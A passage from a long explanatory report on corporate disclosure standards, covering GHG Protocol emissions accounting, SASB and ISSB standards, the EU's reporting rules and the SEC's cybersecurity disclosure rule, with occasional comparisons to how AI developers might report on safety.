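The GHG Protocol therefore requires companies to recalculate the base year after a significant structural change. In its example, a company called Gamma has two business units that each emit 25 tonnes in the first year. In the second year both units produce more and emit 30 tonnes each. In the third year Gamma buys a facility that emits 20 tonnes, bringing its total to 80.

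The facility Gamma acquired emitted 15 tonnes in the first year under its previous owner, so Gamma adds those 15 tonnes to its base year, raising it from 50 tonnes to 65. The increase to 80 tonnes is then 23 percent instead of 60 percent. Gamma makes no adjustment for the growth of its original units, because that growth put more carbon into the air.

Companies must also recalculate base-year emissions after outsourcing or insourcing, a major change of method or the discovery of a serious error, whether the result is higher or lower. Each company decides what counts as a significant change and discloses its threshold. California's voluntary registry instead set one threshold for all its members, a cumulative change of 10 percent of base-year emissions. A similar recalculation rule would stop an AI developer from reporting a jump in safety effort simply because it had bought a smaller company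 with a large safety team.

### How a company can report zero

Electricity from many power stations mixes on the grid, so a factory can't tell which station supplied its power. The factory's owner can, however, buy renewable energy certificates. A wind or solar farm receives one certificate for each MWh it generates and can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. Whoever buys the certificate may claim to have used that MWh of renewable power.

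If a company uses 10,000 MWh a year from a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, the location-based method multiplies its consumption by the grid's average and gives 4,000 tonnes. The market-based method instead calculates emissions from the company's purchases. If the company buys 10,000 certificates from wind farms, it may report zero, even though it still uses the same amount of electricity from the same grid.

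The GHG Protocol's 2015 guidance on Scope 2 requires both figures wherever such contracts are available. Before then, some companies had used the grid average and others their contracts, so their emissions figures weren't comparable. The two figures also inform different decisions. The location-based figure falls when a company uses less power or moves to a cleaner grid, while the market-based one changes with its choice of supplier. Publishing both gives a company credit for buying clean energy and shows readers what it would have reported without those purchases. However, a headline can feature only one figure, and a company that has paid for certificates will naturally prefer the market-based figure of zero.

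*Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues, 2022) examined 115 companies with climate targets under the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks whether companies' targets are consistent with international climate goals. The companies reported that their combined Scope 2 emissions fell by 31 percent between 2015 and 2019. Without the reductions that came from certificates, the fall was only about 10 percent, too little to keep the companies on course for the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The researchers calculated that if the trend continued, 42 percent of the Scope 2 reductions the companies had promised would not happen.

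This calculation assumes that certificates add no renewable generation. Earlier research reasonably supports that assumption, since certificates have often been cheap and many come from wind farms and dams that would have run anyway. But a long-term contract can add generation if it helps a developer finance a new solar farm. The 42 percent is too high if many certificates did lead to new plants, but even half of it would be a serious error in a figure that companies use to prove progress.

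### Matching every hour

Under the 2015 guidance, companies should match certificates to consumption as closely in time as possible, but in practice they can match them over a whole year. A data centre can therefore use certificates from a solar farm to cover electricity it consumed at midnight. In October 2025 the GHG Protocol proposed requiring large companies to match certificates to their consumption hour by hour, and to use only certificates for electricity from places that could plausibly deliver it to them.

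Suppose the company with 10,000 MWh of consumption runs a data centre around the clock and buys 10,000 MWh of solar certificates. If it uses only 4,000 MWh while the solar farm is generating, it could claim only 4,000 MWh as solar under the proposal. At the grid's average rate, the other 6,000 MWh would raise the company's figure from zero to 2,400 tonnes. The actual increase could be larger, because the proposal would apply the emission rate of the power that nobody else had claimed or, if that rate was unavailable, the rate for fossil fuels alone.

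The GHG Protocol justified the change by its principle of accuracy, under which reported emissions should not be systematically too high or too low. It then invited comments, and its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) gives the reasons on each side. Among supporters, 96 percent agreed that hourly matching would better reflect how grids operate and prevent claims of "solar at night". Most also expected it to make clean power more valuable when it is scarce, which would encourage investment in storage and in plants that can run at any hour.

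*Comments on the GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* concludes that these benefits outweigh the added complexity, especially on grids that already have a lot of wind and solar power. According to *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026), Google tracks its clean energy by the hour, using certificates that record when the electricity was generated. This shows that a very large buyer can do it, but it is weak evidence that a retailer with hundreds of leased shops could.

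Among opponents, 87 percent feared the rule would discourage companies from buying clean energy, and 86 percent objected to the cost of collecting and auditing the data. Many countries have no system for issuing hourly certificates. Opponents also doubted the result would be more accurate, because nobody can trace electricity through a grid over an hour any better than over a year. A few added that a company could satisfy the rule with power from old dams, because the proposal didn't require new plants.

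Supporters of hourly claims seem right that they are more accurate, because an annual claim can describe something physically impossible and an hourly one at least rules that out. Critics who object that contracts can't trace electricity are correct, but the objection applies equally to the annual method, which most of them want to keep. The effect on the climate is harder to judge because it depends on how many companies would stop buying and how much more useful the remaining purchases would be. Respondents on both sides cited grid models to support their positions.

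Of the 909 respondents who rated hourly matching, 22 percent supported it and 70 percent gave it little or no support. Among companies the figures were 12 and 82 percent. Academics and non-profit organisations were split almost evenly, and 81 percent of the 21 data and software providers were in favour. Respondents chose whether to take part, and companies were the largest group, so the results are a poor measure of expert opinion. Responses did match financial interests fairly closely, with most of those who would pay for the data opposed and most of those who might sell it in favour. Exempting smaller users was much more popular, with support from 76 percent of the 748 respondents who rated it.

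Tim Mohin, the GHG Protocol's chief executive, told Trellis for *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* that a plurality of respondents wanted a more rigorous standard. That is hard to reconcile with the ratings for hourly matching, though some less prominent changes got higher ratings.

The rule had not changed by late 2026. According to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), its standards board decided in July to develop several market-based approaches instead of simply adopting the proposal. The board also asked its working group to resolve the open questions, and Trellis reported that the group would meet again in September. When the GHG Protocol opened the consultation, it expected to publish a final standard in 2027. The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development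 Plan* (2026) now schedules a draft for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for the fourth quarter of 2028. Much of the delay comes from a new partnership with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has its own carbon accounting standard and approval process.

The SBTi has moved faster. Its new standard for corporate targets makes hourly matching optional, as Trellis notes, but it will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*. A company could then still claim zero emissions from its electricity, but readers would see how much of that claim depended on counting daytime solar generation against electricity used at night.

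Part of the dispute over the market-based figure arises because some read it as a description of the emissions behind a company's electricity, while others want it to give companies credit for helping to clean up the grid. A contract for a solar farm on a coal-heavy grid abroad might reduce emissions a great deal without affecting the electricity that the buyer uses. The GHG Protocol is working on a separate statement for the effects of such actions. This looks like the more promising solution, because the inventory could then be limited to describing emissions. But it would bring back the old difficulty of estimating what would have happened without the contract.

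### How a voluntary standard spread

WRI and the WBCSD could not compel anyone to use the Protocol, but they made it inexpensive to try. World Resources Institute's *The Greenhouse Gas Protocol* describes free electronic tools that guide a company through calculating emissions from vehicles, boilers and industries such as cement, aluminium and paper. Industry associations helped develop several of these tools. A company could enter its fuel bills and get a result in tonnes without hiring a specialist.

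The partners also left reporting programmes to others. Companies that follow the standard don't have to send their figures to WRI or the WBCSD, and the rules are neutral between climate policies. A campaign group, an exchange and a government could use the same accounting even if they disagreed about what companies should do with the results. By 2004, programmes including the World Wildlife Fund's Climate Savers, the Chicago Climate Exchange and California's registry were using the standard or drawing on it.

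The pressure to report came largely from investors. In the early 2000s the Carbon Disclosure Project, now called CDP, began sending the world's largest companies an annual questionnaire on behalf of institutional shareholders. Answering was voluntary, but CDP published the names of companies that did not reply, and a finance director might hesitate to ignore a request backed by the company's own shareholders. Large companies later used the same system to question their suppliers, which brought in many firms without public shareholders.

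The number of companies disclosing through CDP rose from fewer than 5,000 in 2014 to more than 22,000 in 2025, according to the GHG Protocol. These figures count any environmental disclosure, so they measure how far the practice has spread but not its quality. More than 10,000 companies have targets that the SBTi has validated, and each first had to complete an inventory under the Protocol's rules.

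Thousands of companies already used the Protocol by the time legislators began requiring emissions reports. The UK has required listed companies to report their emissions since 2013. The European Union's sustainability reporting rules draw on the Protocol, the ISSB's climate standard requires it, and California is preparing to make large companies report all three scopes. A government starting from nothing would have had to invent the accounting method while persuading companies that it was workable.

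Late adoption into law also has drawbacks. Loose rules were tolerable in 2001 because a company that disliked its figures could choose not to publish them. Once reporting is compulsory, a company's lawyers can use every option in the text to its advantage. Any revision of the rules now also affects legal duties in many countries. The OECD's experts met the same problem when tax laws borrowed their definition of research.

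### Whether disclosure reduces emissions

Companies that report their emissions voluntarily may be those whose emissions were already falling, so the rapid growth in reporting doesn't show that reporting reduces emissions. A legal mandate gives researchers a better test because it also covers companies that would have preferred not to report.

In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) studied the British mandate of 2013. They compared listed companies incorporated in the UK, which had to report, with similar companies elsewhere in Europe, which did not. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they measured how much each group changed after the mandate and attributed the gap between the two changes to the mandate. British companies' emissions fell by about 8 percent relative to the others,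 with no significant change in their gross margins.

The researchers took emissions data from the EU's emissions trading system, which had covered large industrial sites in both groups for years, rather than from the companies' own reports. This makes the result more convincing, because companies could not have produced it by changing how they filled in their annual reports. It also suggests that publicity made the difference rather than measurement, since each site's emissions were already on record. The mandate added a total for the whole company in a document that its shareholders read.

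The 8 percent applies only to part of Scope 1, and not to Scopes 2 or 3, because the trading system covers direct emissions from large sites in Europe. Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for power generators in 2013, so any comparison with the rest of Europe has to separate the effects of the two policies.

Research on a US programme that has required large facilities to report their emissions since 2010 supports a similar conclusion. In *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (2023), Sorabh Tomar found that facilities reduced their emissions by 7.9 percent after the government published the data. The evidence suggested that managers had used the data to compare their plants with competitors'. If so, publishing comparable figures can help reduce emissions even when the public ignores them.

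*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) reached a less encouraging conclusion about the same programme. It studied power plants, which had to report if they emitted more than 25,000 tonnes a year. Plants above that threshold reduced their emission rates by 7 percent, but companies that owned plants on both sides of it shifted emissions from the plants that had to report to those that did not. The study found this shift among publicly traded companies but not private ones. Part of the improvement in the published figures therefore came from moving emissions to plants that did not have to report them.

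## 2011 to 2026: materiality and industry metrics, from SASB to the ISSB

Emissions can be reported in a common unit, but most of the subjects in companies' sustainability reports, such as injuries, water use, bribery and customer privacy, have no unit in common. In 2011 each company largely chose which subjects to cover and how. An investor comparing two banks might find that one reported on recycling and volunteering and the other on its loans to coal mines. That year the engineer Jean Rogers founded the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), a non-profit, to give investors a short list of comparable disclosures for each industry.

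### How SASB chose its metrics

An issue that is important to investors in one industry can be irrelevant in another. A water shortage can close a brewery but hardly affects an insurer. SASB therefore built its own classification, which groups companies that face similar sustainability risks into 77 industries in 11 sectors.

For each industry, SASB's staff looked for issues likely to affect a company's cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. They called these issues disclosure topics and gave each a few metrics, with a protocol for calculating them. According to IBM's *What is the SASB?*, a standard has six topics and 13 metrics. A company can fill in such a list in a few pages, but it can also easily omit whatever SASB left off.

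Working groups from each industry commented on the drafts. Sustainable Brands' *SASB Standards for Tech & Communications Sector Now Open for Public Comment* reports that SASB added data centres' energy and water use to the technology standards after the groups' comments and further research. The groups were less keen on a topic covering products that help customers or society. They doubted that it was material in every industry SASB had proposed it for, and warned that comparable metrics would be hard to find without inviting greenwashing. An AI developer that wants credit for safety research others can use would have the same difficulty finding metrics.

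### What software and internet companies report

SASB wrote six technology standards, and two of them cover most of what AI developers sell.

| Topic | Software and IT services | Internet media and services |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and water | Energy used, with grid and renewable shares; water withdrawn and consumed; environmental planning for data centres | Same |
| Privacy and expression | Advertising and privacy policies; users whose data serves a second purpose; legal losses; official requests for user data; countries that require monitoring or censorship | Same, plus government requests to remove content |
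| Data security | Breaches, the share involving personal data and the users affected; approach to security risks | Same |
| Workforce | Employees who need work visas; staff engagement; diversity | Same |
| Competition | Losses from legal proceedings over anti-competitive behaviour | Same |
| Service disruption | Performance problems, outages and customer downtime; continuity risks | No such topic |

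The metrics mix counts with descriptions. On data security, for example, a company reports how many breaches it had and describes how it finds and deals with weaknesses. Accounting Today's *SASB Releases Accounting Standards for Tech & Comm* reported that 78 percent of the metrics in the provisional technology standards were quantitative. Even one company's disclosures can cover different periods. The *SASB Index* of Guidewire, which makes software for insurers, combines social and governance information for fiscal 2025 with environmental information for 2024.

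Neither standard has a metric for spending on safety or for how often a product works badly while staying online, such as when a model gives customers dangerous advice. Software companies do report how long their customers went without service. The IFRS Foundation's (2022) draft of the software standard's climate section mentions machine learning in a list of the industry's new business models.

The classification also puts competitors under different standards. Anthropic would probably report under the software standard, and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, under the internet standard, because it earns most of its revenue from internet advertising. This does little harm now because the two standards overlap so much. If only one of them gained an AI topic, investors could not use that topic to compare the two developers.

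The revision of the SASB Standards that began in 2025 has so far added nothing on AI safety. The IFRS Foundation's *Enhancing the SASB Standards* lists full revisions of nine standards in July 2025, with narrower changes to 41 others to keep common topics consistent. It lists three more full revisions in March 2026. The twelve fully revised standards cover mining and other extractive industries, food, farming and electricity.

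In the IFRS Foundation's *Priorities for the next phase of SASB enhancements* (2026), the staff recommended revising all six technology standards next and gave the effects of AI as one reason. Technology companies made up 38 percent of a global share index by value, against 16 percent for finance, the next largest sector. According to the IFRS Foundation's *ISSB Update* (2026), all 12 members of the board now in charge of the standards agreed to the recommendation on July 22, 2026, and the staff would start preparing a draft.

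The staff had also considered examining a subject such as AI across all 77 industries, but rejected the idea because they had already struggled to get informed comments from many industries at once. Their choice is practical, but it leaves out banks and hospitals that use AI. It also means consulting a concentrated sector, in which 20 companies account for 74 percent of the market value in that index. Those companies know best which figures they can produce, but they also have the most to lose from an awkward metric.

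### The merger into one board

By 2020 a company had to consult several sets of guidance to satisfy everyone who used its sustainability reports. SASB wrote metrics for investors in each industry, and the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) wrote standards for a wider public. The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which an international body of financial regulators had set up, covered climate risk. Two smaller organisations promoted ways of combining such information with financial reports. Companies complained about the duplication, and investors still could not compare the reports.

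SASB merged with the International Integrated Reporting Council in 2021. That November, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, the IFRS Foundation announced the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). The foundation already oversaw the accounting standards that most countries outside the United States require of listed companies. In 2022 the new board absorbed SASB and the Climate Disclosure Standards Board, and it later took over the TCFD's monitoring work.

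GRI stayed independent because its standards cover a company's effects on everyone, not only on investors. GRI and the ISSB have agreed to align the disclosures they have in common, and they expanded that work in May 2026.

TriplePundit's *Support for Global Sustainability Reporting Standards is Growing* (2026) attributes the ISSB's progress partly to its parent's credibility with investors and partly to its decision to build on existing frameworks. Governments could also adopt its standards without appearing to side with the United States or the European Union. SASB had only its own reputation to rely on and never gained a comparable route into national law.

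### IFRS S1 and S2

The ISSB issued its first two standards in June 2023. IFRS S1 covers all sustainability-related risks and opportunities that could reasonably be expected to affect a company's prospects, and IFRS S2 covers climate. Both use four headings from the TCFD.

Under governance, a company states who on its board oversees these risks and how they stay informed. Under strategy, it explains how the risks affect its business model, finances and plans, and how well it could withstand them. Under risk management, it describes how it finds, ranks and monitors the risks. Under metrics and targets, it gives the figures it uses and its progress towards any goals.

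A port operator that applies S2 would, for example, disclose which board committee reviews flooding, what raising the quays would cost and how the business would fare under different amounts of warming. It would explain how it ranked flooding against its other risks. It would also report its emissions in all three scopes, the share of its assets exposed to climate risks, its climate-related investment, any internal carbon price and any link between climate and executives' pay.

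S1 has no comparable list of metrics for subjects other than climate. Companies must instead "refer to and consider the applicability of" the SASB standards, as ESG Today's *IFRS Foundation Proposes Updates to Agriculture, Power Sector Sustainability Reporting Standards* notes. For example, a software company must consider the SASB metric for data breaches but may decide that the metric doesn't apply.

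This compromise has left some companies unsure what they have to do. Forvis Mazars' *ISSB's project on enhancing the SASB standards* reports that some respondents to the 2025 consultation were confused about the status of the SASB standards. Others found the metrics too prescriptive or doubted that they suited countries outside the United States. Australia removed references to the industry-specific climate metrics when it wrote its own version of the ISSB standards. In October 2026 the ISSB was still working to clarify how the SASB standards relate to its own, according to *SR News* (2026), published by Singapore's accountancy body, ISCA.

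Several reliefs made the standards easier to adopt. In its first year, a company may report only on climate, leave out Scope 3 emissions, omit figures for the previous year and publish these disclosures after its financial statements. Other reliefs are permanent. For difficult items such as Scope 3 emissions and scenario analysis, a company only has to use information available without undue cost or effort, and smaller companies can use simpler methods.

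A company may also withhold commercially sensitive information about an opportunity if disclosing it would seriously damage the expected benefit, but this exemption doesn't cover risks. That distinction would be important for AI developers, whose strongest argument against disclosure is often that rivals would read it.

### What counts as adoption

The ISSB cannot require anyone to use its standards. In July 2023 the international association of securities regulators endorsed them and called on its members to consider adopting them. S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026) counted 35 jurisdictions that had adopted the standards, on a voluntary or mandatory basis, by July 22, 2026, up from 21 at the start of the year. Another 11 planned to adopt them.

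The headline number of jurisdictions combines very different commitments. The IFRS Foundation recognises seven approaches, from full adoption to only permitting companies to use the standards. In June 2025 it published its first 17 profiles of final national decisions, with 14 jurisdictions under full adoption, two under climate only and one under partial adoption. Sorting the entries in Deloitte's *Adoption of IFRS Sustainability Disclosure Standards by jurisdiction* (2026) gives a more recent picture, although that source leaves out some jurisdictions that S&P Global counts. The table omits the EU and the United States, which wrote their own rules.

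| Position on July 13, 2026 | Number | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted both standards | 23 | Australia, Bangladesh, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ghana, Japan, Malaysia, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, Philippines, Qatar, Rwanda, South Korea, Sri Lanka, Taiwan, Tanzania, Thailand, Türkiye, Uganda |
| Adopted, starting with climate only | 2 | Jordan, Singapore |
| Issued local standards, with duties still partial or undecided | 5 | Canada, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, UK |
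| Committed or consulting | 7 | Ethiopia, Kenya, Maldives, Nepal, New Zealand, Switzerland, Zimbabwe |

Even 23 is an upper limit for full adoption. Australia's law makes only the climate standard mandatory. Bangladesh applies the standards to banks and finance companies. Peru applies them to large companies that its regulators don't supervise, so they don't yet bind its listed companies, banks or insurers. In June 2026 Brazil, an early adopter, dropped its plan to make the standards mandatory for listed companies, which can now choose not to report if they explain why.

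Elsewhere governments have gone further than they planned. In July 2026 South Korea lowered the threshold for companies that must report starting in 2028 from 30 trillion won of assets to 10 trillion, citing energy prices and the conflict in the Middle East. By October the UK's financial regulator had confirmed that listed companies would start to report on a "comply or explain" basis, covering direct emissions from 2028 and subjects beyond climate from 2030.

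### Investors or everyone

The European Union built a rival model with its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022, which requires companies to follow the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS). These standards use double materiality, meaning that a company has to report a matter that passes either the financial or the impact test. Under the ISSB standards, a company has to report its effects on outsiders only if they could affect its own prospects.

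Financial materiality gives companies, auditors and courts a common test. Investors have different strategies, but they all want to know what a company is worth, so companies can leave out information that could not change investors' view of that value. Impact materiality has no such limit, because neighbours, employees and campaigners want to know different things. A report written for all of them can make it hard for any of them to find what matters most to them. Securities regulators also have the legal powers to enforce disclosure to investors. Governments can deal with harm to others more directly than through disclosure, by limiting pollution or making companies pay for it.

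This argument is weakest where no law makes the company pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a factory's waste costs local fishermen €20 million a year, while its owner earns €5 billion and expects at most €1 million in fines. An investor can reasonably ignore the waste. Under the ESRS, the owner would have to consider how serious the damage is, how far it spreads and how hard it is to reverse. The fishermen might need that information to bring the lawsuit that would make the damage financially material. A purely financial test can keep a harm out of the report because the people who could sue over it don't know about it.

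Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested, so an accident that bankrupts a company costs them the same whether it harms a thousand people or a million. Both accidents would be financially material, but investors would have little financial reason to ask which was more likely. This hardly matters for most companies, but it matters a great deal for a frontier developer that warns of catastrophe in its own prospectus.

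Such harms may eventually affect shareholders, as Chakravorti expects some of AI's harms will, but climate change took decades to do so. The ISSB's test is the better one for investors choosing between companies because it keeps reports short and comparable, but it is inadequate for people who may suffer the harm.

A government can use both. Switzerland has consulted on letting companies combine the ISSB standards with GRI's, which would cover impacts. China has written double materiality into its own version of the ISSB standards. Combining them in one report is difficult. According to TriplePundit, EU regulators suggested in April 2026 that a single report could satisfy both sets of rules, as long as information on impacts did not obscure what investors needed. France's main employers' federation and its banking federation were among those who feared that information on impacts would be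 treated as less important, and the regulators dropped the idea within weeks.

### Europe cuts its own rules

The European Commission adopted the first European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) in 2023. There were twelve standards with more than 1,000 data points, and about 50,000 companies were eventually supposed to use them. Companies could leave out topics they judged immaterial, but they had to examine every topic first. The largest listed companies published their first reports in 2025.

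By then the Commission had already proposed cutting back the law, citing the burden on companies. In April 2025 the EU postponed reporting by two years for companies that had not yet begun. In December its legislators agreed to limit the law to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, and the change took effect on March 18, 2026. The old rules could cover a company with 250 employees. The Commission had estimated that its own, less sweeping proposal would exempt about 80 percent of the companies covered.

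The EU also reduced what companies must disclose. EFRAG, which drafts the European standards, proposed removing about 60 percent of the mandatory data points, and the Commission adopted revised standards on July 3, 2026. The EU also dropped its plan to write separate standards for each sector. Esterer, McGeachin and colleagues (2026), in *International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) and International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) Technical*, explain that companies may now use the SASB standards to meet the requirement for disclosures specific to their business. This was a considerable concession, because EFRAG had objected to the ISSB's reliance on those industry metrics.

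Some of the cuts brought the European rules closer to the ISSB's, while others moved them further away. Scenario analysis is now optional under the ESRS but compulsory under IFRS S2. Esterer and colleagues note that the ESRS reliefs for acquisitions and for preparing metrics also go further than the ISSB's. A company that uses these reliefs can't claim to comply with both sets of standards.

The EU kept double materiality, the principle its critics disliked most, but exempted most of the companies and cut much of the detail. This suggests that detailed mandates are vulnerable because each data point visibly costs thousands of companies money, while few readers would miss any one of them. But this is only one case, and European politicians were also worried about competing with the United States and China. Brazil retreated from the ISSB standards even though they are much shorter, which shows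 that keeping a standard short gives it only limited protection from being rolled back.

Timing probably also played a part. The Frascati Manual started short and grew as statisticians found out what they needed. The EU started with more than 1,000 data points and began cutting before most of the companies covered had filed a report, so few investors had come to rely on the figures and few companies had recovered the cost of collecting them. Member states may now let companies below the new thresholds stop after their first report.

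## 2011 to 2026: the SEC's rules on cybersecurity and climate disclosure

The SEC wrote its own rules, on cybersecurity in 2023 and on climate in 2024, rather than adopting the ISSB standards. Public companies have followed the cybersecurity rule since December 2023, but none has had to follow the climate rule.

### From guidance to a rule

In 2011 the SEC staff who review companies' filings published guidance on cyberattacks. No disclosure requirement mentioned cybersecurity at the time, but the staff pointed out that general duties, such as the duty to describe the main risks to the business, could oblige a company to report cyber risks and attacks. In 2018 the commissioners issued guidance that extended this advice and warned insiders not to trade shares on knowledge of a breach.

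The guidance explained existing duties without adding any. When it adopted the final rule, the SEC (2023) wrote that companies differed in how much they disclosed about the cause, scope and importance of an attack. Some placed the information among unrelated risks, where investors could easily miss it. There was also evidence that companies were underreporting attacks.

The SEC proposed specific requirements for cybersecurity disclosure in March 2022 and received more than 150 comment letters. It adopted a narrower version on July 26, 2023, by three votes to two, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* (2023). The rule added an item on incidents to Form 8-K, which companies file after significant events, and a description of risk management to Form 10-K, the annual report.

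### What a company must do after an attack

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K covers cybersecurity incidents, which the SEC defines as unauthorised occurrences that jeopardise a company's information systems or the data in them. Related attacks can count as one incident. The definition includes systems a company uses but doesn't own, so a breach at a cloud provider may require a report from the provider, its customer, both or neither. An AI model that gives dangerous advice while running normally would not fit this definition, so any item for AI incidents would need a different definition.

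The company must then decide whether the incident is material. The SEC uses the Supreme Court's definition of financial materiality, which is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the information important. Lost revenue counts, and damage to the company's reputation or the prospect of a lawsuit can count too. Some commenters wanted a numerical threshold, such as a percentage of revenue. The SEC refused because a theft of sensitive data can be material before anyone can quantify the harm.

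A company could postpone its report indefinitely by never making this decision, so it must decide "without unreasonable delay". In the SEC's examples, a company breaks this rule if a board committee puts off its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, or if the company extends its internal deadlines for assessing attacks to gain time.

The company has four business days to file after it decides that the incident is material. Suppose it discovers an intrusion on Monday, June 1, 2026, and concludes on Thursday, June 11, that it is material. Its report is due on Wednesday, June 17, more than two weeks after the discovery. If the investigation reasonably took until August, the report would not be due until then.

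In the report, the company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely material impact on the company. It doesn't have to give technical details that would hinder its response. If it doesn't yet know something the item requires, it must say so and file an amendment within four business days of finding out.

The US Attorney General can delay the report by notifying the SEC in writing that publishing it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and a second can add up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a third can add up to 60 days, but only for national security. In the example, these delays could postpone the report from June 17 to October 15. The SEC would have to approve any longer delay by special order.

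### The annual description

The annual requirement is Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of rules on what companies disclose outside their financial statements. A company must describe any processes it has for assessing, identifying and managing material cybersecurity risks, including whether it uses outside assessors or auditors and whether it monitors risks from its suppliers. It must also say whether cyber risks have materially affected the business or are reasonably likely to.

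A second part covers governance. The company explains how the board oversees cybersecurity risks and how directors learn about them. It also describes management's role, including the relevant expertise of the people in charge.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee wanted the same information in registration statements, because companies about to sell shares may face greater cyber risks. The SEC declined in order to limit the burden, so Anthropic didn't have to include an Item 106 description in its prospectus. It will need one in its annual reports.

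### What the SEC dropped

Most of the changes between the proposal and the final rule removed detail.

| Proposed in 2022 | Final rule | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Report whether an incident is continuing, whether the company has fixed it and whether data were stolen | No separate requirement | Details could help attackers |
| Report minor incidents that become material when added together | Only related incidents count together | Companies would have had to track every minor event |
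| Describe prevention, recovery plans and changes made after past incidents | No separate requirement | Details could help attackers, and companies might copy the list instead of choosing suitable defences |
| State how often the board discusses cybersecurity | No separate requirement | The SEC wanted less detail and did not want to push companies towards a particular form of governance |
| Name directors with cybersecurity expertise | Dropped | Directors with general experience of risk can oversee specialists |

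The first change probably hurt investors the most. One of the first things a shareholder would want to know is whether hackers took customers' data, and disclosing that tells the hackers nothing new. A company must still report a material theft, but the company decides whether a theft is material.

The SEC also rejected several additions that commenters requested, including requirements that companies quantify their cyber risk and disclose whether an independent party had audited their security programmes. It said nobody had identified a metric suitable for a mandate, and it rejected the audit disclosure for similar reasons. As a result, investors receive descriptions that are hard to compare, and the rule doesn't require anyone independent to check them.

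### Early filings and the staff's correction

In the first months, many companies used the new item to report incidents they did not consider material or had not yet assessed. Microsoft, for example, reported in January 2024 that hackers had read some of its employees' email but that the attack had not materially affected its operations. Of the 26 companies that had used Item 1.05 by the end of 2024, only seven identified a material impact in their first filing and two more in an amendment, according to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025). Companies may have thought it safer to file an unnecessary report than to file late.

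On May 21, 2024, Erik Gerding, who led the SEC division that reviews filings, published *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (Gerding, 2024). He encouraged companies to report immaterial or unassessed incidents under another item, such as Item 8.01, which covers miscellaneous events, rather than the item for material incidents. He worried that investors would otherwise mistake minor incidents for serious ones. His statement had no legal force, but companies followed it.

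| Companies reporting an incident | Before the statement | After it, to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Under Item 8.01 | 6 | 28 |

Three companies appear in both of the later figures because they filed first under Item 8.01 and then under Item 1.05. If each is counted once, four or five companies a month reported incidents in both periods. The correction therefore changed which item companies filed under much more than it changed how many reported.

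The staff also wrote to individual companies. In July 2024 AT&T disclosed under Item 1.05 that hackers had stolen call and text records of nearly all its customers, but said it had not determined whether the theft was likely to affect its finances materially. The staff asked why the company had used that item. According to Debevoise, AT&T argued that an incident could be material without having any material impact to disclose, and the staff disagreed.

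AT&T's position is understandable, because a shareholder might reasonably consider such a large theft important before anyone knows what it will cost. The first estimate of the cost can also be badly wrong. UnitedHealth, a health insurer, reported an attack on its payments subsidiary in February 2024, a day after discovering it, and said it had not determined that a material financial impact was likely. The attack cost it about $3 billion that year. Under Gerding's statement, a company that already considers an incident material can report it at once and add the impact later.

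### Penalties and the SolarWinds case

The SEC's 2024 penalties were for statements companies had made before the new rule. In October the SEC settled with four technology companies affected by the attack on SolarWinds, a software maker whose updates Russian hackers had used to break into its customers' systems. Unisys paid $4 million, Avaya $1 million, Check Point $995,000 and Mimecast $990,000. According to the SEC, Unisys had described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew hackers had stolen gigabytes of its data.

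In December the bank Flagstar agreed to pay $3.5 million. It had told investors in January 2021 that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer information. The SEC alleged that, the day before that statement, the bank had learned that attackers had taken names, social security numbers and account balances. The SEC also found that Flagstar's procedures didn't say who should judge whether an attack was material, or how. Flagstar neither admitted nor denied the findings.

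The SEC had sued SolarWinds itself, along with its head of security, in 2023. One of its claims was that the company's weak cybersecurity broke a law on internal accounting controls. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed that claim, ruling that accounting controls exist to keep financial information accurate. The judge also dismissed most of the other claims, but let a fraud claim about a security statement on the company's website proceed. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case and gave up the right to bring it again.

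These cases suggest that the SEC can punish a company for misdescribing its security more easily than for having poor security. The surviving claim against SolarWinds concerned a statement the company had published voluntarily. A listed AI developer that exaggerates its safety work on its website could therefore face a similar claim, even though no rule requires it to describe that work.

### Did disclosure improve?

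Companies disclosed 60 percent more cybersecurity incidents after the rule took effect, according to the law firm Paul Hastings, which examined 75 disclosures from 48 companies between December 2023 and October 2024 (IT Brew, *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year*, 2025). Attacks may also have become more common, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the increase came from the rule.

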